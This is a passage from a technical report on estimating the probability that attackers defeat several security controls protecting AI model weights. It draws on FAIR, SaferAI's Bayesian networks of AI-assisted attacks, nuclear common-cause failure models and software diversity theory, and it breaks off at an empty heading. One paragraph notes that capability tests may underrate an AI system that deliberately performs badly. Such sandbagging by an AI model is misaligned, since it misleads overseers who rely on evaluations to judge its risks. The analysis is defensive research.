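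Le, Chen and colleagues had already turned part of FAIR into a network in *Incorporating FAIR into Bayesian Network for Numerical Assessment of Loss Event Frequencies* (2018). FAIR sorts threats into five classes by severity, and they wanted to rank threats to electricity grids within the same class. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the whole of FAIR as a network, then compared the network and FAIR's standard tool with a simulation of a million samples. Both matched the simulation closely when the inputs followed FAIR's own assumptions. When the frequency of loss events had a long tail, meaning that very high numbers were possible, the standard tool was much less accurate. In one test it put the 99th percentile of losses at 29,705, compared with 43,254 for the network and 42,892 for the simulation. These tests check the arithmetic and do not compare either version with real losses.

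An extension more relevant to correlated failure replaces FAIR's single vulnerability figure with a small network of three weak points and two controls. A control can protect more than one weak point, so a badly deployed control raises several probabilities at once. The numbers are illustrative. An analyst could use the same approach to attach a Bayesian attack graph, which assigns probabilities to the steps an attacker can take through a computer network.

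Sienkiewicz, in *Extending FAIR*, also criticizes FAIR for traditionally treating risks as independent. For example, two applications may each look low-risk even though both rely on the same identity provider. The proposed remedy, the Unified Linkage Model, sorts connections into adjacency, where one system can affect its neighbor; inheritance, where settings, privileges or flaws pass from one system to another; and trust, where one party relies on another, as a company does when it accepts sign-ins from an outside service. Someone building a Bayesian network could use the model as a checklist of possible arrows, but it does not produce probabilities, so the numbers in the tables would have to come from elsewhere. In *Governing Complexity in the Age of AI*, Sienkiewicz (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet formally piloted the model or validated it empirically, so it is unknown whether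 the checklist finds dependencies that analysts would otherwise miss.

### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted attacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published results from nine Bayesian networks that model cyberattacks by people using AI. The scenarios use RAND's scale of attackers and range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each network combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. None of the scenarios is about stealing model weights, but the same method would apply.

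To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as initial access, lateral movement from one machine to another, and exfiltration (getting data out). They include a tactic only if failing at it could stop the whole attack. Another node represents the AI's score on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The node's value is the hardest task the AI can complete, and it affects the probability of each step.

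Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five experts with different backgrounds. Each estimate consists of a best guess and a range, and Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to it. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values.

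Drawing one expert at a time matters because experts tend to be optimistic or pessimistic across all their estimates, so the choice of expert acts as a shared cause of those estimates. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 0.2 probability of success and another gives each 0.8. Averaging the two for each step and then multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Multiplying each expert's numbers and then averaging the results gives 0.16, about five times as much.

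### Is the previous step enough?

Each step's probability in these networks is conditional on the benchmark score and on success at the previous step only. Leaving out the benchmark, the calculation is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

whereas the chain rule requires P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) for the third term, and so on. Murray and colleagues argue that the short form gives the same overall probability because every step is necessary, so that an attack that fails at any step fails altogether.

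The two forms can give different results even when an attack must defeat every control. Suppose the three-node example had a third control that depended on the sign-on service in the same way, and a thief had to defeat all three. The true probability of success is 0.026, but the short form gives 0.0875 × 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.0135, about half as much. The third control fails in 39 percent of the attacks that defeat the second, but in 75 percent of those that defeat both the first and the second, because two failures are stronger evidence of a compromised service than one. With five such controls, the short form is too low by a factor of about eight, while multiplying the marginal probabilities gives a result too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

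The argument does hold if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. A thief who is sending data out has normally broken in and found the data first. Experts who estimate the probability of this step given success at the previous one will probably imagine an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps, so their answer will be the full conditional probability. But Murray and colleagues also note that the order of the terms need not match the order of the attack, and that a tactic may occur several times, so experts could read the question differently. Asking for the probability given success at all the earlier steps would remove the ambiguity without requiring more estimates, since no other combination of earlier outcomes contributes to a successful attack.

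They add that conditioning on the benchmark helps capture correlation between steps. This is true of correlation caused by the AI's ability. But a weakness in the victim's defenses, such as one sign-on service shared by several controls, has no node of its own and affects the result only if the experts allow for it in their answers.

The networks are meant to estimate the overall probability of a successful attack. According to the paper that describes them, they have too few parameters for arbitrary inference. For example, they cannot give the probability that one tactic succeeds given that another has, so an analyst could not use them for the kind of update that raised release approval's failure probability from 0.0875 to 0.39.

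In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with October 2025 AI systems than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### The objection that the tables are guesses

*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) confirms that analysts usually build cyber risk networks by hand, because incident data are too scarce for a computer to learn the probabilities. A skeptic could therefore say that a Bayesian network only disguises guesswork. The guesses can also be poor. One of SaferAI's nine human experts gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave identical answers for easy and hard benchmark tasks. A test by Murray and colleagues was somewhat more encouraging. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities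 they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. However, the test involved only one reviewer, and it is easier to spot a wrong probability than to estimate one correctly.

Multiplying the two controls' failure probabilities also relies on a guess. It is equivalent to a network in which each control fails with probability 0.0875 whether or not an attacker has compromised the sign-on service. Hardly anyone who knew that both controls relied on the service would choose those numbers. Less extreme guesses than the original ones still leave a substantial dependence. If the service is compromised in 1 percent of attacks instead of 5 percent, the probability that both controls fail is 2.7 times the product of their individual failure probabilities. If a compromise defeats each control with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, it is 2.3 times the product.

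A guessed network can be less accurate than multiplying the marginals. If the true share of attacks with a compromised service is 1 percent, the true probability of joint failure is 0.009. An analyst who assumed 5 percent would overstate it almost fourfold, while one who multiplied the correct marginals would understate it by a factor of 2.7. The network's error is at least on the cautious side, and a reader can see the 5 percent assumption and dispute it. Reporting results for a range of plausible tables, here from 0.009 to 0.034, would be more honest than reporting one figure.

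Varying the tables does not account for a shared cause that is missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues identify one that could distort all of SaferAI's models at once. The models' inputs depend on tests of what AI systems can do, and a test may underestimate a system because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added this possibility to the networks, its estimated probability would outweigh every other parameter.

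## Common-cause failure in nuclear safety and its use in security

A Bayesian network can contain only the shared causes an analyst has thought of. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. They model the causes they know about individually and cover the rest with a parameter estimated from records of past failures.

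### Why redundant pumps and generators are not independent

A nuclear plant has spare pumps and generators so that it can keep the reactor cool if some fail. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attempts.

In the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the numbers "impossibly optimistic". Bartel writes that the Atomic Energy Commission attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating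 common-cause accidents, and gives the example of two pumps that both fail because staff maintained them incorrectly.

On March 22, 1975, a fire started at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, in a cable room below the control room that two reactors shared. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), it damaged cables for safety systems and their backups, disabling all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of the other. The plant had two separate sets of safety equipment so that one could stand in for the other, but one fire damaged both. This was unexpected, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and operators had to improvise a way to cool the core using a pump from another system.

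*Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle* (Rubel, 1976) collects less dramatic cases. Pieces of fish clogged the cooling passages of emergency generators, which overheated. At another site, three emergency generators failed to take up their load because the engine room was too cold for their speed governors to respond quickly. A fault tree includes only the causes its analyst has thought of, and Rubel concluded that fault trees would have done little to reveal most of these causes in advance.

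### Coupling factors and common-cause component groups

A coupling factor is something components share that allows one cause to affect several of them. If a maintenance manual used for two pumps contains an error, the error is the cause and the shared manual is the coupling factor. Components can also share a design, a manufacturer, a location or operating conditions.

A common-cause component group is a set of components, usually similar ones, with a high potential to fail from the same cause. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, mostly limits a group to components that do the same job in the same system, largely because the failure data come in that form. The NRC acknowledges that leaving out links between systems is not conservative, but says that including them would make the groups too large for existing models.

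Deciding which components belong in a common-cause group takes judgment. The NRC notes that components from different manufacturers can have the same design. Hardware of different designs can also share a weakness, as can separately written software. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals the shaft failed on both motor-driven and steam-turbine-driven feedwater pumps.

Two sign-in servers running the same software would form a group under the NRC's definition, but the five controls in front of the model weights would not, because they do different jobs. Applying the nuclear method to these controls therefore goes beyond that definition, although an attacker with a stolen administrator account might well defeat several of them.

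### Explicit and residual dependence

If two pumps share an electrical supply, the analyst can model that dependence explicitly and estimate the probability of losing the supply separately. A single parameter covers all residual dependence, meaning any dependence not modeled explicitly, such as that caused by an installer's repeated mistake or an unnoticed flaw in a shared part.

The parameter should not cover anything already in the diagram, or the model will count the same cause twice. The NRC's failure database therefore excludes events that analysts would normally model explicitly, according to *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026), a critique from the Electric Power Research Institute and the reactor company Westinghouse. They find the boundary less clear in practice. For example, one code in the database covers cases such as a diesel generator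 that fails because its storage tanks are empty, but they would either model the tanks separately or count them as part of the generator.

A shared identity provider at an AI developer belongs in the diagram because the security team knows about it. A residual parameter would cover less visible links, such as an administrator who makes the same configuration mistake in two systems.

### The beta-factor model

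Engineers were modeling dependent failures by 1974, when Fleming published *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. The simplest model now in use, the beta-factor model, divides each component's failure probability Q into two parts. A share β comes from causes that defeat every component in the group at once. The rest comes from causes that affect only one component. For a group of n components,

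P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term is the probability of a shared cause, and the second is the probability that all n components fail separately. (The formula is approximate because it ignores a small overlap between the two.)

In the five-control example Q is 0.1. Suppose that β is 0.05, another invented number, so that one in 20 of each control's failures comes from a cause that defeats all five. Then

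0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)⁵ = 0.005 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.005

The thief succeeds in 1 attack in 200 instead of 1 in 100,000, and the dependence ratio is 500.

| Number of controls | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0140 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0050 |

Extra controls can't bring the result below the probability of the shared cause, here βQ = 0.005. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* makes the same point about redundant systems. In this example, a third control more than halves the risk, but a sixth would reduce it by only about 0.1 percent. Halving β would halve the risk, so a company with five controls would do better to separate them than to add another.

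The beta-factor model is equivalent to a Bayesian network with one parent, present with probability βQ, and makes the severe assumption that this parent causes every control to fail with certainty. With β = 0.05, the phi coefficient for any two controls is less than 0.05, compared with 0.11 in the compromised laptop example. Yet the probability that all five controls fail is ten times higher under the beta-factor model, because the compromised laptop gave the attacker only a 30 percent chance of defeating each control.

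The model also requires every component in the group to have the same Q. US plant operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, but the NRC still considers it potentially useful when information about common-cause failures is limited or unavailable, as it usually is for security teams.

### Alpha factors

A shared cause may defeat two components out of three and leave the other working. Alpha factors allow for this. In a group of m components, αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

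αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events in which k components failed from the same cause. Suppose that 100 failure events in groups of three pumps include 95 that disabled one pump, three that disabled two and two that disabled all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. For pumps that staff test in turn rather than all at once, the NRC gives the probability that all three fail as

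(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

The three terms cover separate failures of all three pumps, a shared failure of two pumps plus a separate failure of the third, and a shared failure of all three. If Q is 0.1, the total is 0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.002, or about 0.0033. The beta-factor model with β = 0.05 gives 0.0059 because it assumes that every shared failure disables all three pumps.

Causal alpha factors are alpha factors calculated separately for each cause of failure. For each cause, an analyst divides the number of events that disabled k components by the number of all failure events from that cause. The NRC's version has five groups of causes: faults inside the component, design, environment, human error and everything else. The ordinary alpha factor is the average of the groups' factors, weighted by each group's share of all failure events.

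The purpose is to assess real incidents. If a pump fails because of a design error, an inspector wants to know how likely the same error was to disable the other pump. An ordinary alpha factor also counts failures caused by heat, wear and poor maintenance, which had nothing to do with the design error. Plant operators had complained about this.

### What the US failure data show

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimates that Idaho National Laboratory produces for the NRC. For a pair of motor-driven pumps, the alpha factor for both failing to start is 0.0107, so about one failure event in 93 disables both. The factor is 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes.

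As with phi, the same alpha factor has a larger proportional effect on the joint failure probability when the pumps are more reliable. Assuming each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, the probability that both fail is almost 12 times the product of their individual failure probabilities. If each failed once in ten attempts, the joint probability would be only 9 percent higher than that product.

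The database behind these estimates contains fewer and fewer recent events. A complete failure is one that disables every component in the group.

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Total | 405 | 16.9 | 69 |

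A tenfold fall in the yearly rate is good for the plants but makes the parameters harder to estimate. The laboratory updates them every five years from the latest 15 years of data. Its current estimates use data from 2006–2020. The next will use 2011–2025, dropping some of the years with more events. Ma and colleagues think meaningful estimates may require a new method.

With so few events, the results depend heavily on the prior, a starting estimate that analysts adjust to the data. Until recently, analysts used one prior for all types of equipment. When the laboratory developed separate priors, the alpha factors for pumps were 40 to 70 percent lower than in the general prior, while those for strainers, which filter debris from cooling water, were two to three times higher. Ma and colleagues recommend the equipment-specific priors and prefer the resulting estimates to causal alpha factors,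 which pool data from dissimilar equipment.

Wishart and colleagues are more critical of the causal version. About a quarter of its entries have an error factor above 20, which usually means that the 95th percentile is more than 20 times the median, and 5 percent have an error factor above 10,000. They would discard every entry above 20 and ask experts instead where a model needs a number. They also found inconsistent coding. In one case, the database lists faulty construction or installation as the cause of a shared failure, but an inadequate procedure as the cause of both individual failures that made it up.

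Even the number of events depends on the source. Wishart and colleagues cite 434 for 1997–2020, against 405 in the table, while the NRC's handbook gives 341 for the longer period 1989–2021. The difference presumably comes from what each count includes, and analysts have to decide what qualifies as a common-cause failure.

### Applying the method without a failure database

Security has no record comparable to the nuclear database, so any β for the five controls is a judgment. That database covers similar equipment over decades and includes independent failures as well as shared ones, and several reviewers check each event. To build an equivalent, companies would have to report which controls failed and which held in each attack, including attacks that did no damage.

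The formula can still be used to find how small β must be for multiplying the failure probabilities to be roughly right. With five controls and Q = 0.1, the product is 0.00001. If β is 0.0001, the shared term is also 0.00001, so the probability of joint failure is about twice the product. Anyone who relies on the 1 in 100,000 figure is therefore assuming that fewer than one in 10,000 of a control's failures come from a cause that defeats all five.

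For pairs of motor-driven pumps at US nuclear plants, where engineers separate redundant equipment, the corresponding share is about one in 100. Five different controls may well have fewer weaknesses in common than two similar pumps. But their share would have to be about 100 times smaller than the pumps' for multiplying their individual failure probabilities to come within a factor of two of the true joint probability, and it is hard to see how a security team could demonstrate that.

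### Attackers who look for the shared cause

A more serious objection is that attackers choose what to attack, whereas pumps fail by accident. Rubel breaks the probability of a common-cause failure into the chance that a weakness exists, the chance that nobody finds and corrects it in time, and the chance that a real emergency triggers it. For the generators in the cold engine room, Rubel put the chance of triggering between 0.001 and 1. The highest value was for cold weather that also cut off the outside power supply, so that the plant needed its generators when they were least likely to work.

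An attacker who knows of a shared weakness can trigger it deliberately, which puts the chance of joint failure close to 1. A β estimated from accidental failures would then be much too low. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, raises the same concern about industrial plants, where one intrusion can compromise several safeguards that risk assessments treat as independent.

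The nuclear data contain a partial parallel. Extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks a plant's water intake, caused 21 common-cause events from 2006 through 2020. For such causes, the alpha factor for a pair of components is 0.219, about ten times the general average of 0.0205. Wishart and colleagues argue that these failures are not random and should not be included in an average. An analyst should model the debris as the event that starts the accident and estimate how likely each component is to fail as a result.

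The same treatment suits a cyberattack. The analyst would start with an attack by a particular tier of attacker and estimate each control's failure probability given that attack and the state of any component the controls share. This is again a Bayesian network, and it needs no β for the causes it includes. But a capable attacker may know of a shared weakness that the analyst does not, so any β for the remaining causes should probably rise with the attacker's tier.

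### Software that changes

A pump may stay in service for decades, while a company may patch its sign-in software every month, so a parameter estimated from last year's incidents could reflect flaws that no longer exist. Patching can also create a shared cause of failure, since one faulty update may reach several controls on the same day.

Nuclear plants change too, though more slowly, and analysts have dealt with this by discarding old data. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reports that the data began in 1985 for the 2003 estimates, in 1991 for the 2005 estimates, and in 1997 for estimates from 2009 onward. Each starting year was chosen to exclude earlier years with many more failures. A security team could do the same, but a period short enough to reflect its current software might contain no joint failures.

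Digital equipment is also a problem for the nuclear industry. Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, duplicate digital controllers fail together, which fits the usual definition of common-cause failure. In the second, a digital system that several other systems depend on fails. They say that analysts should model the second kind explicitly. An identity provider is a shared system of this second kind, so a general parameter would be the wrong way to represent its failure, even by nuclear practice.

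### The part of the method that carries over

A security team cannot reuse the nuclear numbers, but it can divide dependence the same way, by putting the shared causes it knows about in the diagram and adding a β for the residual dependence. It can then report results for a range of β values. For the five controls, raising β from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the probability of joint failure from about 0.0001 to 0.01, or from 11 to 1,000 times the product of their individual failure probabilities. A range this wide is a reason to look for more shared causes to model explicitly.

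The earlier example of two approval controls and a sign-on service shows why both steps are necessary. With the service in the diagram, both controls failed with probability 0.034. Suppose there is also a residual β of 0.05 in attacks where the service is sound. The probability of joint failure in those attacks rises from 0.0025 to 0.0048, and the overall probability rises to 0.037. If the team had left the service out and applied the same β to each control's marginal failure probability of 0.0875, it would have estimated the probability of joint failure at only 0.011, less than a third of the correct value.

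## Attacker skill and task difficulty as hidden shared causes

Two controls with separate machines, vendors and administrators can still fail in the same attacks because they face the same attacker. Someone who has defeated one control is probably more skilled than the average attacker, and so more likely to defeat the next. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this effect in the 1980s while studying programs that fail on the same difficult inputs.

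### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked whether programs fail independently when separate teams write them to the same specification without contact with one another. Engineers call these programs versions. A system that runs two versions side by side may fail only if both fail on the same set of inputs.

They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write to that specification. Each case x then has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on it. Teams that work separately make separate draws, so both programs fail on a given case with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which case will come next, so the analyst has to average over all of them:

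P(one fails) = mean of θ

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero if all cases are equally difficult and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the mean of the square exceeds the square of the mean, so the probability that the versions fail together is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible cases.

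| Case | Share of all cases | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 |

Two separately written programs each fail with probability 0.0058. Both fail on the same case with probability 0.0037, which is 110 times the 0.000034 (0.0058 squared) expected if their failures were independent. When the first program fails, the case must be one of the difficult 1 percent, so the second program fails with probability 0.0037 / 0.0058, or 64 percent.

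Even reliable programs can fail together more often than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than 10 percent of programs to fail. Five versions that decide by majority vote are about 100 times more reliable than one, but they would be more than 100,000 times more reliable if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same tendency in programs written by AI coding agents. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

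The model describes averages, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different cases. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that its difficulty function is practically impossible to measure, because measuring it would take many separately written programs. The model therefore gives the likely direction of the error from assuming independence, but not its size for a given pair.

Salako and Strigini (2013) draw the model as a Bayesian network in which the case is a parent of both failures in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*. The diagram is like the one for two approval controls and a sign-on service, except that the common parent is not a piece of equipment and would not appear on a system diagram.

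### Littlewood and Miller's extension

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to work in different ways. One team might have to use method A and the other method B, with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

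The covariance can be negative, as in the earlier formula for two intrusion detection systems. Here, this happens when cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

For example, suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and programs written with one method fail on the first kind with probability 0.19 and on the second with probability 0.01, or 0.1 on average. Two programs written with this method both fail with probability 0.018. If the second program is written with a method that has these two probabilities reversed, both fail with probability 0.0019, less than a fifth of the 0.01 expected under independence.

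Such negative correlation is possible but rare. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues found it in some pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program (*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, 2026). Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in advance for a real system.

Other things being equal, mixing methods makes joint failure less likely, even when the correlation stays positive. With three methods and five programs, a split of two, two and one is better than a split of three, one and one. But a very different second method may also be much less reliable, in which case two programs from the better method could fail together less often than a mixed pair.

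### Skilled and unskilled attackers

The same mathematics applies if attacks replace cases and controls replace programs. An attack by a skilled attacker is then a difficult case for every control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each of the five controls in front of the model weights with probability 0.9. The other nine pass each control with probability 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. For any one attacker, the controls fail independently. The marginal failure probability of each control is

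0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.1

as in the earlier examples. The probability that all five fail is

0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × (1/90)⁵ = 0.059

or about 1 in 17 instead of 1 in 100,000. The dependence ratio is about 5,900, compared with almost 50 in the compromised laptop example, although here the controls share no component at all.

The figure of 0.1 is accurate as an average, but no attacker has exactly that probability of getting past a control. The first control stops nine in ten attackers, and 90 percent of those who get through are skilled, so the other four controls together stop only 41 percent of the attackers who reach them. A sixth control of the same kind would reduce the risk by 10 percent, rather than the 90 percent predicted by multiplying the average failure probabilities.

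### Estimating one attacker tier at a time

The effect disappears if the analyst makes a separate estimate for each group of attackers.

| Attackers | Share of attacks | Each control fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Others | 0.9 | 1/90 | 1 in 5.9 billion |

In each row, the last figure is the fifth power of the one before it, and the dependence ratio is 1. Weighting the two results by their shares of attacks gives the correct total of 0.059. The 1 in 100,000 figure is wrong because it comes from averaging over attackers before multiplying.

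RAND's security levels and Dean's 95 percent threshold each refer to one attacker tier at a time, so they avoid this mistake. A company can do the same by hiring testers to attack its controls. The failure rates they find apply to attackers of about their skill, so multiplying those rates is at least reasonable. Rates from an incident log that mixes amateurs with state agencies are not suitable for multiplying.

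To calculate yearly risk, the company also needs to know how many attacks come from each tier. In the example, almost all the risk comes from skilled attackers, so if they made up 1 percent of attacks instead of 10 percent, the total would fall to about 0.006. Better data on the unskilled majority would hardly change the total.

Some variation remains within a tier. RAND's third tier, for example, puts crime syndicates and insiders together. Attackers with equal budgets may differ in what they know, such as an unpublished flaw in a product. Littlewood and Strigini include this remaining variation in their formula for two intrusion detection systems, A and B:

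P(both miss) = sum over attack types of P(type) × [P(A misses | type) × P(B misses | type) + covariance within the type]

The covariance within a type is zero if at least one of the systems is equally likely to miss every attack of that type. An analyst can get closer to this condition by dividing attacks into narrower types. Littlewood and Strigini suggest defining types by conditions such as heavy or light network traffic as well as by the attacker's method.

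The effect of the remaining variation depends on the tier. For skilled attackers in the example, the Fréchet upper limit on the probability of defeating all five controls is 0.9, so the estimate of 0.59 is too low by a factor of 1.5 at most. For the others, the upper limit is 1/90, which is 66 million times the estimate. Suppose one in 100 of them has a leaked tool that beats each control half the time, while the average for the group stays at 1/90. Their probability of defeating all five controls rises from 1 in 5.9 billion to about 1 in 3,200. Tiny estimates for weak attackers are therefore the least trustworthy, although the correction here adds only 0.0003 to the total.

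Even after fixing the attacker, the analyst is still uncertain about the controls. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that teams develop their versions in isolation. Salako and Strigini extend it to teams that share an influence, such as an ambiguous specification, which makes the versions' failures correlated even for a known case. Similarly, one administrator may have made the same configuration mistake in two controls, so an attacker of any tier who gets past one would be more likely to get past the other. This dependence still needs its own node or a residual β.

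### Probability and deliberate attacks

Engineers developed these models for accidental failures. A common objection to using them in security is that attackers act deliberately and not at random.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that the objection confuses the cause of a failure with the defender's knowledge of when it will occur. They compare it with an old argument that probability does not apply to software failures because a faulty program fails every time it meets the same conditions, which overlooked that nobody knows when those conditions will next arise. Similarly, an attacker may have a definite plan, but the system's owner does not know who will attack next or how, and the attacker is uncertain about the system. Many of these events happen only once, so the probabilities have to express strength of belief instead of long-run frequency.

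They accept that intent makes some difference. Once attackers discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so the argument applies best to the first intrusion of a new kind. They also accept that past data are almost useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. They still defend using probabilities in such situations, because a comparison between two designs can hold over a wide range of assumed values, and because anyone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" has already made an informal judgment of probability.

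This is a good argument for using probabilities, but it does not justify treating the mix of attacks as fixed, as both software models do with their cases. Attackers can change methods after studying the defenses. In the two-method example, suppose the two kinds of case are two kinds of attack and the programs are controls. If both controls are weak against the first kind, attackers who learn this will use only that kind, and the probability of joint failure doubles from 0.018 to 0.036. If the controls have opposite strengths, the probability of joint failure is 0.0019 for either kind of attack, so attackers gain nothing by switching. A defender who expects attackers to adapt should look at the worst kind of attack as well as the average.

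Attackers also have limited time and money, which works in the defender's favor. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) analyzes a motor controlled through three encrypted channels, where an attacker needs the keys to two channels to forge commands. Accidental causes can threaten all the channels at once, but an attacker can't use the effort spent searching for one key to search for another. The attacker's best strategy is to find one key before starting on the next. An attacker who can search a fraction τ of the possible keys finds one key with probability τ and two different keys with probability about τ²/2, which is half the result of multiplying the two single-key probabilities.

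For five keys, the probability is about τ⁵/120. If the five controls worked like this, and 0.9 was a skilled attacker's probability of defeating one control by spending all their effort on it, skilled attackers would defeat all five with probability 0.005 instead of 0.59. The total for all attackers would be 0.0005, still about 50 times the product of the marginals. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that finding one key does not help with the next, but an attacker who has stolen an employee's account can often use it against several controls.

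Gashi and colleagues also find that different keys help least against strong attackers. An attacker needs about ten times as much effort for two keys as for one to have a 2 percent chance of success, but twice the effort is enough for a chance of 50 percent or more.

### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making controls less likely to fail together. One is separation, which means isolating the controls from shared causes of failure, for example by giving them different machines, power supplies and administrators. At best, separation makes the controls fail independently, but it will usually fall short of that because the same attack still reaches every control. The five controls in the skilled-attacker example are completely separate, but their dependence ratio is still 5,900.

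Forced diversity means deliberately building controls in different ways so that an unavoidable shared influence affects them differently. For example, a company might choose two detection products that use different algorithms, without knowing which attacks each will miss. The products' failures could then be negatively correlated, but only by luck. Most of the security proposals that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed in 2004 relied on separation or forced diversity.

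In tailored diversity, the designer uses knowledge of each control's weaknesses to make each control strongest against the attackers most likely to get past the others. The table shows what this could do for the developer if only one of the five controls, the limit on outgoing data, changes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Fails against skilled attackers | Fails against others | Marginal failure probability | All five controls fail |
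|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the other controls | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.059 |
| Unaffected by skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0066 |
| Tailored to skilled attackers | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.00066 |

Both versions of the limit stop nine in ten attacks overall, but the tailored one makes theft 90 times less likely than the first. A limit built into hardware might come close to the second row, since an attacker who impersonates an employee doesn't get a faster connection. The first row is more realistic if an administrator can switch the limit off remotely.

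The same measure can reduce correlation between failures under one threat but not another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of placing servers far apart, which makes a single fire or flood less likely to disable them all but does not protect against a flaw in software they all run. If physical attackers have few people, distance may even make failures negatively correlated, because a team sent to one site is not available for the other.

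Tailoring requires failure rates for each type of attack, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that evaluations of intrusion detection systems often gave only averages. With rates by type, a designer may find that the two best detectors are not the best pair. The designer can also calculate an upper limit on the probability of joint failure, without assuming independence within a type, by taking the lower of the two failure rates for each type and averaging over types. For the two controls with opposite strengths, this limit is 0.01, so even in the worst case they fail together no more often than two independent controls with the same marginal failure probabilities.

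## Measured dependence between security products

The direct way to measure dependence is to give several programs or products the same inputs, count how often they fail together, and compare that count with the number expected if they failed independently. Software engineers were doing this by the mid-1980s, and testers have since counted joint failures among antivirus engines, firewalls and AI systems.

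### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

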